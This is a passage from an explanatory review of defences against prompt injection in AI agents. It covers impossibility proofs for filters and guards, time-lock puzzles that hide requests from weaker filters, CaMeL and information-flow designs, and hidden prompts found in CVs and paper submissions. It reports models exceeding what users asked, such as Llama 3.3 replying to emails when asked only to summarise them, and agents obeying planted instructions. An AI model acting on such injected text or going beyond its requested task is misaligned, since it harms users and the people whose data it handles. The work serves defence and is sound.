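Other proofs concern filters around a model. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, which is a program *D* that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. A function *f* scores how harmful the model's response to a prompt would be, and a prompt counts as safe if its score is below a threshold τ. Three properties would be desirable in a wrapper:

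- Continuity: similar prompts receive similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- Completeness: every prompt scores below τ after the rewrite.

The theorem is that no wrapper has all three if some prompts are safe, some are unsafe, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning it is all in one piece.

The argument relies mainly on the wrapper being continuous, meaning that its output cannot suddenly jump. Suppose that a prompt is a number between 0 and 1, that this number is also its harm score, and that a prompt is safe if its score is below τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe.

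If the wrapper need not be continuous, it can leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and replace every prompt at 0.5 or above with 0, which preserves every safe prompt and makes every result safe. This is in effect a refusal, since every dangerous prompt is replaced with the same harmless one. Bhatt and colleagues give this example themselves and state that their theorem does not cover blocklists, output filters, training, changes to the architecture, human review or systems that may reject inputs. The theorem therefore does not apply to a guard model that can block an email.

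Real prompts are strings of tokens, with nothing in between two neighbouring strings, so it is unclear what continuity means for them. The paper adds a version for finite sets that doesn't need continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and never gives two prompts the same rewrite, every unsafe prompt stays unsafe. This is because a wrapper that turned an unsafe prompt *u* into a safe prompt *v* would also leave *v* unchanged, so both would have the same rewrite. But a refusal deliberately gives different prompts the same rewrite, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a complete defence works this way.

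Under a stronger theorem, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if the harm score rises steeply enough near the threshold, compared with how far the wrapper can lower it. The researchers tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a grid of prompts arranged by how indirect they were and how much authority they claimed. The three cells that the theorem predicted would remain unsafe did so. However, the wrapper in this test moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which harm fell fastest, so its changes did little to reduce harm. Other wrappers did much better, but they could jump, so the theorem did not apply to them. One that could move a prompt by up to eight cells made all 66 of the grid's unsafe cells safe.

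The trilemma does not depend on computing power, so a faster machine would not help a wrapper that meets its conditions. It applies only if the model behind the wrapper responds harmfully to some prompts, so it cannot show that every model must. The group verified its proofs with Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning. That is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but Lean cannot check whether the assumptions describe real prompts.

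### Policies that no algorithm can decide

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a November 2026 technical report by Amer, Kinczel and Long, examines when a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. It treats a policy as a set of forbidden strings and assumes that the model can produce any finite string. Under these assumptions, such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine in finite time whether any given string is forbidden.

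An algorithm can check any output against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever do something harmful when it runs. Take any program that does nothing harmful and add one harmful action at the end. The new program does harm exactly when the original one finishes. A guard that could always predict harm could therefore predict whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. When a policy is undecidable in this way, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

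The theorem holds even if the guard has unlimited time and memory, so the limit is hard to overcome with better hardware. But it also assumes outputs of unlimited length, and real models have a maximum. They can therefore produce only finitely many outputs, and a table could in principle list the right verdict for each one. That table might be far too large to build, so this exception may have little practical use.

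A guard can also make infinitely many mistakes but rarely make one in use, because the mistakes can all fall on strings that almost never appear. Amer and colleagues show that for any given pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes.

Their limit covers ordinary code as well as language models. It concerns what a text would do, regardless of who had the authority to request it. They warn that an agent does not meet their assumptions just because it reads documents. The same report explains why controlling actions is easier than judging text. Nobody can always determine from a program's text whether it will ever try to send an email, but code that sees every action and can stop it only has to recognise the attempt.

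### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) limits the guard's computing power instead. Its main theorem concerns a filter that screens prompts, runs much faster than the model and cannot see the model's weights. This is realistic for a small guard model in front of a large assistant. The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts are highly varied and that the filter must let nearly all of them through.

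The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A well-known puzzle asks for

*r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* again and again, *t* times in a row, and that extra computers don't help. The maker of the puzzle knows the primes and can take a short cut. Ball and colleagues show that an innocent-looking prompt could contain a request locked behind such a puzzle, which the model has time to solve and the filter does not.

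For this to cause harm, the model must look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues construct such a model mathematically, so their theorem proves that some models, though not necessarily all, cannot be protected by a filter that runs much faster than the model. They concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. It is also easy to imagine a milder imbalance, in which a large assistant can decode text that its small guard cannot.

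Their other results cover stronger filters, but in more artificial settings. Two cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation, but assume a model that cooperates with the attacker through cryptographic keys. Another covers filters on the output, even ones that run for longer than the model, but there the researchers construct the standard of harm as well as the model.

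Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model's internals cannot make it safe. This conclusion concerns filters that have to recognise harmful meaning, which some external boundaries don't need to do. For example, a rule that the assistant may write only to the user's contacts checks the address in each call the assistant makes, so it doesn't need to detect a hidden request.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and is the only one of the four sets of proofs that has clearly passed peer review. The papers by Pant, Bhatt and their colleagues show no sign of peer review, and Amer and colleagues label theirs a preprint, version 0.1. Much of the mathematics is standard, so a reviewer would probably focus more on how well the assumptions fit real assistants.

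### Any reader can be deceived

None of these proofs shows that every general-purpose model must fail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) come closest in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, with an argument they call informal. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The approval may be real, or the sender may have invented it. If the text is the same in both cases and the assistant has no other evidence, it cannot tell them apart. It must risk either paying a fraudster or ignoring a genuine approval. As with a false account number, separating instructions from data would not help.

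They also tested how models handle claims of authority. Users asked only for a summary of their email, and some of the emails falsely stated that the assistant already had permission to reply. Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply in 54.0 per cent of these cases, and a version trained with SecAlign did so in 88.2 per cent. The false claim made little difference, since the rates were still 49.8 and 85.1 per cent when the email merely said that an automatic reply would be fine. The models' main failure was going beyond what the user had asked for, and better training might correct that.

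The argument about the refund is harder to rebut, because it applies to any architecture. But it assumes the assistant cannot check the claim. If the assistant can look up the approval in a record the sender cannot edit, the two cases are no longer the same. The argument also does not rule out a system that is reliable but sometimes unhelpful. A system that refused every refund without a verified approval would stop this fraud but delay some honest employees.

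An accountant who received the same email would face the same difficulty. Employers trust people with money even though people fall for forged invoices. No person could withstand every possible deception, so it would be unreasonable to require that of a model before giving it a job. If a model were as hard to fool as a careful accountant, that would be a good reason to let it do similar work under similar conditions.

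Those conditions include limits on what any one employee can do. The payment system caps the amount she can release by herself, and a change to a supplier's bank details may require a call to a number already on file. Someone who deceives her can take only what she has the power to release. But Amer and colleagues warn that a human approval step does not by itself amount to responsible oversight, and a second signatory who approves everything adds no protection.

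A model may even need tighter limits than a person who is equally hard to fool, because an email that fools one copy of the model may well fool the others. An inbox assistant that can read the whole mailbox and send email to any address has much looser limits than the accountant.

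## Where should the boundary be instead?

An engineer can protect the inbox assistant by assuming that an email has already steered the model and using ordinary code to limit what the model's output can cause. Similarly, a cap on what an accountant can pay out works whether or not someone has deceived her. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They apply this to the agent's answers too, because a link in an answer can leak data, as an image address did in EchoLeak.

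David C writes that the worst outcome of a prompt injection is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. With the inbox assistant, the attacker could read every message and write to anyone in the user's name. The developer can reduce the damage by withholding some tools or placing a check between the model and the tools.

The check has to be a deterministic rule in program code, so that the same input always gets the same decision. It also has to examine something the sender cannot disguise. The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested was deterministic, but a reworded secret could have passed it. A rule about email recipients avoids this problem because it checks the address in the call, which is the address the mail server will use.

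### Four rules for granting capabilities

Least privilege, a general rule of computer security, gives a program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that only summarizes mail needs permission to read it but not to send it. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes two ways to restrict agents. OpenClaw, the personal agent, can run its tool calls in a container, which limits the files and processes they can reach on the host machine. The container is optional, and OpenClaw's documentation warns that it is "not a perfect security boundary". Another program, nono, has the operating system's kernel enforce a list of permitted resources, which the model cannot override. Neither measure would stop the assistant from emailing out the tax documents, because its ordinary work requires permission to read and send mail.

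Least privilege sets permissions according to the task. David C recommends a rule that also depends on what the model has read. Under this rule, which came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Taken literally, this is very strict. A stranger may email the user but may not read her mailbox, so an assistant that had read the stranger's email would lose access to the rest of her mail. David C draws the milder conclusion that a model processing mail from outsiders should have no privileged tools. Both versions require knowing who wrote the text, which is hard when a colleague's email quotes a stranger's.

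*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) covers only the theft of private data. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Users can create the combination by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers. One server for the code-hosting service GitHub had all three by itself, since it could open private projects, publish changes and read public reports that anyone can file.

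Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent should have at most two of them within a session. If it needs all three, it should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's own example is an inbox assistant, which could satisfy the rule in three ways:

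- It reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, and may use the whole mailbox and send replies.
- It reads mail from anyone and may send messages, but has no access to real private data, for example because it runs in a test environment.
- It reads mail from anyone and may use the mailbox, but sends new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

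The last version would suit most users best. The first is less safe than it looks because a close friend may forward a stranger's message.

The four rules give different answers for some agents:

| Agent | Least privilege | Privilege drop | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads strangers' mail and the mailbox, and can send to anyone | Permits it if the task needs it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Requires supervision |
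| Reads strangers' mail and the mailbox, and can delete messages but not send any | Permits it if the task needs it | Forbids it | Does not cover it | Requires supervision |
| Has no private data, reads strangers' posts and can publish replies from a company's account | Permits it if the task needs it | Forbids it | Does not cover it | Permits it |

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it covers changes of state, whereas his own trifecta covers only data theft. He later added an objection to Meta's diagram, which marked agents like the one in the table's last row as safe. That agent has no secrets to leak, but a stranger could still make it publish something harmful. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most severe consequences, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

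The phrase "within a session" leaves another gap, because an agent's saved notes can carry text from a malicious email into later sessions. The software therefore has to treat the notes as untrusted input in those sessions, unless it records where each note came from.

### Two models and a controller

A designer who wants an assistant with all three properties can divide them between two models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model, which receives the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them and carries out the actions. A request to summarise the latest email would run like this:

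1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model calls for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name `$VAR1`.
3. The privileged model calls for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
4. The quarantined model writes the summary. The controller stores it as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
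5. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

The privileged model works with the names and never receives the email or the summary. An instruction in the email to forward the tax documents therefore reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot forward anything. Willison allowed one exception, which is that the controller may pass on answers it can verify. For example, if the quarantined model must choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its answer is on the list before passing it to the privileged model.

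Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated and less pleasant to use, and one bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

The design also had a flaw that he missed. Suppose the user wants to send a document to an address that appears in a meeting note. The privileged model can't read the note, so it has the quarantined model find the address. Text in the note can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the controller would then send the document there.

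### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes this flaw and a system that addresses it, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request like one the inbox assistant might receive. Suppose the user writes, "Send the report to the address in Bob's last email."

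The privileged model first turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has read the request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the user's mail. The program might look like this:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for the report", email, EmailAddress)
report = get_file("report")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
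```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program line by line. On the second line, it gives Bob's email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return something formatted as an email address.

The interpreter also attaches labels to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds, one for the sources a value came from and one for the people who may read it. When the program computes one value from another, the labels carry over. By the last line of the program, they might be as follows:

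| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | Bob's message (untrusted) | The user and Bob |
| `address` | Bob's message, through the quarantined model (untrusted) | The user and Bob |
| `report` | The user's own files | The user and the colleagues she has shared it with |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_email` might require that the user has already approved the recipient and that the recipient is allowed to read everything in the message.

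Now suppose Bob's last email quotes a message from a stranger, and hidden text in the quotation gives the stranger's address as the one to use for all reports. The quarantined model returns that address. It passes the format check because it is a valid address, and the program's four lines are still exactly what the user wanted. Without the labels, the interpreter would send her report to the stranger. Fixing the plan protects the choice and order of the actions, but it does not fix the address.

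The policy catches the substitution on the last line. The address came from an untrusted source, the user has not approved it, and its owner is not allowed to read the report. The interpreter blocks the call or prompts the user to approve it.

CaMeL stops the assistant from acting on a stranger's choice of recipient without permission, but it does not determine whether the address is genuine. Someone with authority has to decide that. If Bob had written from a new job and given his new address, that address would have the same labels and the policy would block it too. An attacker also keeps a little influence, because he could replace Bob's address with that of another approved contact who is allowed to read the report.

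The guarantee depends on what the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of such agents, includes a CaMeL-style run in which the policy for sending email requires a trusted subject and body but has no condition on the recipient. The call passes even though the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email and is still labeled untrusted, so untrusted text can determine where the message goes.

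According to the same work, an ordinary tool-calling agent could not use this policy because the check would always fail. Such an agent writes each subject and body after reading the email, so everything it writes depends on untrusted text. The division between the two models allows some values to remain trusted.

CaMeL satisfies two of Anderson's requirements much better than a system prompt does, because the interpreter checks every tool call and no email can alter its code. Anderson also requires that someone can verify the mechanism, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers named a lack of formality as a limitation.

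CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks part of the policy before anything runs. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a diagram of every path the program could take, and a standard verification tool searches those paths for violations. For example, a policy might forbid sending messages to untrusted recipients. A plan that extracts Bob's address from a chat channel and then messages him breaks that rule even if nothing in the channel is malicious, so CaMeLoT rejects it without calling a tool. CaMeL would have read the channel and called the quarantined model before refusing. CaMeLoT also handles requirements about the whole run, such as closing every ticket the agent opens, which CaMeL cannot naturally express because its policies apply to one call at a time. CaMeLoT raises some false alarms because the diagram simplifies loops and can include paths the real program would never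 take.

### When one agent calls another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. One queried a database, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator divided the work between them. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

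The database agent and the orchestrator behaved correctly. Their planning models never read the database's contents, so their plans were the same with and without the attack. But the orchestrator's plan inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a line that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. Under a mild assumption about what one agent can ask of another, they find that every such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data.

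Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives the agents two channels. Requests contain only trusted text, and untrusted values travel separately with their labels, so the receiving agent's planning model never reads them. The researchers tested five models on MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark they built. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two figures suggests that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploit laundering, so the Slack demonstration is better evidence that the weakness matters. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on tool calls, so their figures measure how well it protects the plan, and a false address could still have got through.

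### Six patterns and what each gives up

CaMeL is one of several ways to apply the principle. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They therefore describe six designs for agents that do less:

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results | Any request the developer did not foresee, and any reasoning about results |
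| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Changing the plan in response to what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Answers too rich for the restricted format |
| Dual model | A model with tools handles only the names of untrusted values, and a model without tools reads them | Planning that depends on the content |
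| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks that nobody can write out as a program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model processes the results | Details of the request that would have helped with the answer |

How much influence untrusted text retains depends on the design. In a map-reduce system that collects invoices, a malicious instruction in a file can at worst cause that file to be counted as an invoice. Under plan-then-execute, if the user asks to send the day's schedule to their boss, a calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but it can change the body of the message.

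Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss three designs for an email and calendar assistant, one of which fixes the plan first. They expect this design to lose no usefulness in most cases, and consider it "very unlikely" that the choice and sequence of actions should depend on untrusted data. That holds for a request to tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, if the plan can include a loop over recipients who aren't yet known. It is harder to accept for another of their examples, in which the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender requests. The plan can be to find out what the sender wants, search for it and reply, but the email then determines what the assistant searches for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that hidden text in such an email could make the assistant look up extra sensitive information and encode it in the reply.

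### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels come from a branch of computer security called information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s. It gives each value a level of confidentiality *C*, for how secret it is, and a level of integrity *I*, for how far the system can trust it. Girrens and Wang set out the rules for language-model agents. If the levels form a simple ranking, a value computed from two others gets the label

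(*C*, *I*) = ( max(*C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub>), min(*I*<sub>1</sub>, *I*<sub>2</sub>) )

The result is as secret as the more secret input and only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, no matter which model wrote it. A value may flow to a destination, such as a tool, only if

*C*<sub>value</sub> ≤ *C*<sub>destination</sub> and *I*<sub>value</sub> ≥ *I*<sub>destination</sub>

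In the report example, each label gives confidentiality first and integrity second, where 1 means private or trusted and 0 means public or untrusted. The report has the label (1, 1), and the address from Bob's email has (1, 0). The call that combines them has (1, 0), because one untrusted argument makes the whole call untrusted. If the mail tool may receive private data but requires trusted arguments, its label is (1, 1). The call meets the confidentiality condition, since 1 ≤ 1, but it fails the integrity condition, since 0 < 1, so it is blocked.

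The labels also have to cover decisions. Suppose the user says, "If Bob's email says the meeting is off, delete it from my calendar." The meeting's name comes from the user's request and is trusted, but Bob's email determines whether the deletion happens. Information-flow control therefore gives every step inside the "if" the condition's label. The deletion then counts as untrusted, and a calendar tool that requires trusted input will reject it.

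CaMeL's policies are more flexible than this uniform rule. They can name the people who may read a report, or apply different conditions to the recipient and the body. But Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantees then depend on each tool's policy being correct. The run with the unchecked recipient illustrates this.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, which labels data as an ordinary agent alternates between planning and using tools. Everything the planning model reads affects the label of its context, so one untrusted email can restrict all its later tool calls. FIDES limits this effect by hiding selected data from the planner. The agent can change its plan along the way, at the risk that the planner sees some untrusted text.

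### Keeping the labels until Tuesday

None of this helps if the agent saves a value but loses its label. Girrens and Wang designed SPA, published in August 2026, for agents that reuse earlier results. For example, a user might save an invoice with an attacker's account number on Monday and ask the agent to pay it on Tuesday.

For each request, SPA's planning model writes one complete plan in a small special-purpose language. The language has six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, pass text to a quarantined model, display something, choose between branches, and repeat steps for each item in a list. It does not allow arithmetic or free-form code, so a checker can trace every value through the plan before any tool runs. If the checker finds a forbidden flow, SPA stops and reports a failure. It does not return the error to the planner for another try, so nobody can use repeated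 rejections to revise an unsafe plan until it passes. CaMeLoT lets the planner repair a rejected plan using a counterexample from the verification tool. This seems safe enough because the counterexample comes only from the plan and contains no untrusted text.

When a plan finishes, SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. The description gives the value's format, its purpose and the request that produced it. On Tuesday the planning model reads only the descriptions, not the invoice itself. It can still work out that it needs Monday's invoice details and write a step to retrieve them. Retrieving the value restores its untrusted label. If the payment tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects the plan before any payment is made.

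The uniform rule would also reject a legitimate invoice, because account numbers on invoices nearly always come from outside and the rule cannot distinguish a supplier's real number from a thief's. Girrens and Wang suggest that future systems could set separate requirements for each argument, or raise a value's trust level after an explicit check, such as comparing the account number with the one on file.

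### How much work still gets done

AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks, measures attacks and completed work together. Girrens and Wang ran 949 combinations of a task and a planted instruction, using GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. They also turned the 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, to test whether results and attacks carry over from one request to the next. *AutoDojo* (2026), a successor to AgentDojo that generates its own attacks, reports results for a much stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with and without the detector PIGuard. The last column gives the tasks completed when there was no attack:

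| System | Attack succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SPA, complete plan only | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| SPA, complete plan and flow control | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA over several requests, complete plan only | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| SPA over several requests, complete plan and flow control | 0.2% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro, no defence | Below 10% (fixed attack) | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard | 0.0% (fixed attack), 8.2% (AutoDojo's attack) | 54.4% |

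On single requests, fixing the plan alone stopped all but four of the 949 attacks. Adding flow control stopped those four but reduced the share of work completed by 24 percentage points. About 53 per cent of runs ended because the checker rejected the plan, usually for passing a tool's untrusted output to a tool that required trusted input. Over several requests, SPA had rejected the plan in two of the runs recorded as successful attacks with flow control, so AgentDojo's scoring program probably scored them incorrectly.

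The benchmark is a weak test of flow control, which on these figures alone seems to add too little protection to justify the tasks lost. The attack mostly plants instructions, which a fixed plan already ignores, while flow control is meant to stop false values. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack hardly tests for delayed poisoning of stored results. Choi and colleagues' forged records are a better test of labels. In that test, tracking where data came from stopped every attack, but again far fewer tasks were completed.

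Some of SPA's losses come more from the model than from the labels. Even without flow control, the small model completed only 53 per cent of single requests, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the losses from multi-CaMeL tended to shrink with more capable models and were modest for the strongest. A better planner makes fewer mistakes in its programs, but it cannot make an address from an email trustworthy, so rejections for that reason would remain.

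SPA can also hide the installed tools' descriptions from the planning model, which would protect it from poisoned descriptions like those in *MCPTox*. The planner makes up the tools it needs, and the software looks for real ones that match. About three-quarters of these runs failed because the software found no match, and the completion rate for single requests fell to 14.1 per cent without flow control and 6.7 per cent with it. Hiding stored values from the planner reduced performance much less. When an earlier result was available, SPA with flow control retrieved it in 89.9 per cent of cases.

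Detectors can reduce task completion as much as architectural defences do. PIGuard lowered DeepSeek-v4-Pro's task completion by 35.1 percentage points, a larger drop than flow control caused for SPA on single requests, and AutoDojo's attack still succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different models, but a developer who avoids architectural defences because of lost work may lose as much with a filter, which offers no guarantees.

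*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a lighter form of enforcement that had a smaller effect on completed work. It added policy checks to AgentDojo's tool calls, which reduced completed work by 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in interactive use. The paper also tested the checks with a model it treated as already compromised, as this kind of design assumes. In 14 of the 18 cases that the checks did not stop, the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. If the user has asked the assistant to update a scheduled payment, a rule about types of action will also allow an update that serves the attacker. The other four cases came from gaps in the policy.

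AgentDojo may understate how much fixed plans limit an agent. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes longer tasks that require the agent to adjust its plan, and some in which a third party's instructions are helpful. The school's form is one such task. A plan written before the assistant reads the school's email cannot list the steps requested in it.

Users can reduce the risk by leaving less for the agent to decide. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the request left the most to the agent and 13.9 per cent when the user had specified it fully. In CaMeL, likewise, if the user types Bob's address herself, the address is trusted and the policy no longer has to stop the call.

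### Who writes the policies

The CaMeL paper describes prompt injection as "not fully solved", partly because users have to specify and maintain security policies. It also raises the concern that users may tire of approving too many actions. Willison, who praised CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, is nervous about any design that makes ordinary people think about policies. After two decades of involvement in application security, he still hadn't fully worked out Amazon's cloud permission system. He hopes for good defaults and a clear interface.

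If a policy labels a tool's output as trusted when strangers can write to it, attacks get through, and if it labels too much as untrusted, the assistant refuses legitimate work. Policies also need revision whenever the tools change, which happens often, as PromptArmor found.

A developer can start with something much smaller than CaMeL. For example, ordinary code could let the assistant send mail only to addresses in the user's contacts or in her own request, and hold everything else for her approval. An engineer can read this rule in a minute, and it would stop the assistant from sending her tax documents to an unknown address on its own, whatever a stranger's email contained. The assistant must not be able to add contacts, because otherwise an email could make it add the attacker first.

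## What can a boundary outside the model not protect?

The rule about contacts would keep the tax documents in the mailbox, but it would not help a user whose assistant leaves an unpaid invoice out of a summary. The assistant is allowed to show her the summary she asked for, and doing so sends no private data elsewhere. Although a programmer can list acceptable addresses in advance, nobody can specify what a correct summary of tomorrow's mail will contain. CaMeL's labels would correctly mark the summary as untrusted, but that is of little use to someone who has to rely on it.

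Attackers can also change a model's answers more easily than its actions, as the *BrowseSafe++* tests showed. A wrong answer is one of several possible harms for the inbox assistant, but in hiring, peer review and medicine, a score or recommendation is often the model's only output.

### Screening job applications

David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs against the requirements. A candidate hides text in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview. The system exists to approve some candidates, so a rule that blocked approvals would make it useless.

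Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs for hidden text. The CVs came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that now uses their detectors. In their main detector, ordinary code flags text a person could not see on the page, such as letters smaller than four points or nearly the same colour as the background. A model then reads only the flagged passages and classifies each as deliberate or a formatting accident.

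The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1 per cent. In the longer-running of the two collections, the share was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025.

The researchers call their estimate a conservative lower bound, but their own checks don't quite support this. In the samples they reviewed by hand, about 14 per cent of the flagged CVs were false alarms. At that rate, the 62,029 CVs they also ran through a second detector would include about 110 false alarms, compared with 41 confirmed cases that only the second detector found. They read another 100 CVs that both detectors had passed and found no cases, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3 per cent. The true share could be slightly lower than 1 per cent or several times higher.

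More than 90 per cent of the hidden passages in the CVs contained no instructions. Candidates hid lists of skills or invented experience, and some did so in 2019, when the target would have been a keyword search. Detectors built to find injected commands therefore did badly. In a test on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which had hidden text, PromptGuard found five of the 100 and PromptArmor found seven. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged more than 9,000 CVs that had no hidden text.

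Zhang and colleagues measured how often candidates hide text, but not whether hiding it gets them interviews. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that it can, based on experiments in which even a little added self-promotion changed the ranking of candidates. The effect was strongest among similarly qualified candidates when few of them tried it, and it faded quickly as more did. It was weaker between candidates of different quality, but near the cut-off it sometimes lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. If only about one real CV in a hundred contains hidden text, most candidates who hide text have few rivals doing the same, which is when it helps most.

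An employer can show the recruiter the text that the software extracted next to the page as a person would see it, or delete invisible text before the model reads the CV. The main detector costs only about $0.0001 per CV. But these controls only address hidden text. A candidate who lists the same invented skills in ordinary black type passes all of them, so someone still has to check the candidate's references.

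### Reviewing scientific papers

Some scientists have also hidden prompts in their papers to influence any language model that reviews them. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports that several such papers were found on the preprint server arXiv in June 2025.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) tested such a prompt on 1,441 papers. The hidden text asked for a positive review that did not highlight negatives. It raised the average rating by about 0.35 points, to 7.21, but the topics of the strengths and weaknesses in the reviews hardly changed. The researchers compared them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and got 0.0003 for strengths and 0.0010 for weaknesses. An editor would therefore have seen the usual criticisms under a slightly higher score. (The measure compares topics, so it could miss a change to gentler wording.)

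Larger effects in other tests need careful interpretation because the models often rated papers highly without any injection. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, examined 1,000 model-written reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Simple injections pushed acceptance as high as 100 per cent, but many of the models were already accepting more than 95 per cent. In a small test of two papers, *Publish to Perish* found average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without any hidden prompt, which left little room for improvement. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that even papers ICLR had rejected scored above the borderline before anyone altered them, perhaps because their authors had revised them since. The models' tendency to overrate papers may do more damage than the hidden prompts, and removing every hidden prompt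 would not fix it.

A hidden prompt's effect also depends on how the reviewer words the request. In the informal tests described in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments.

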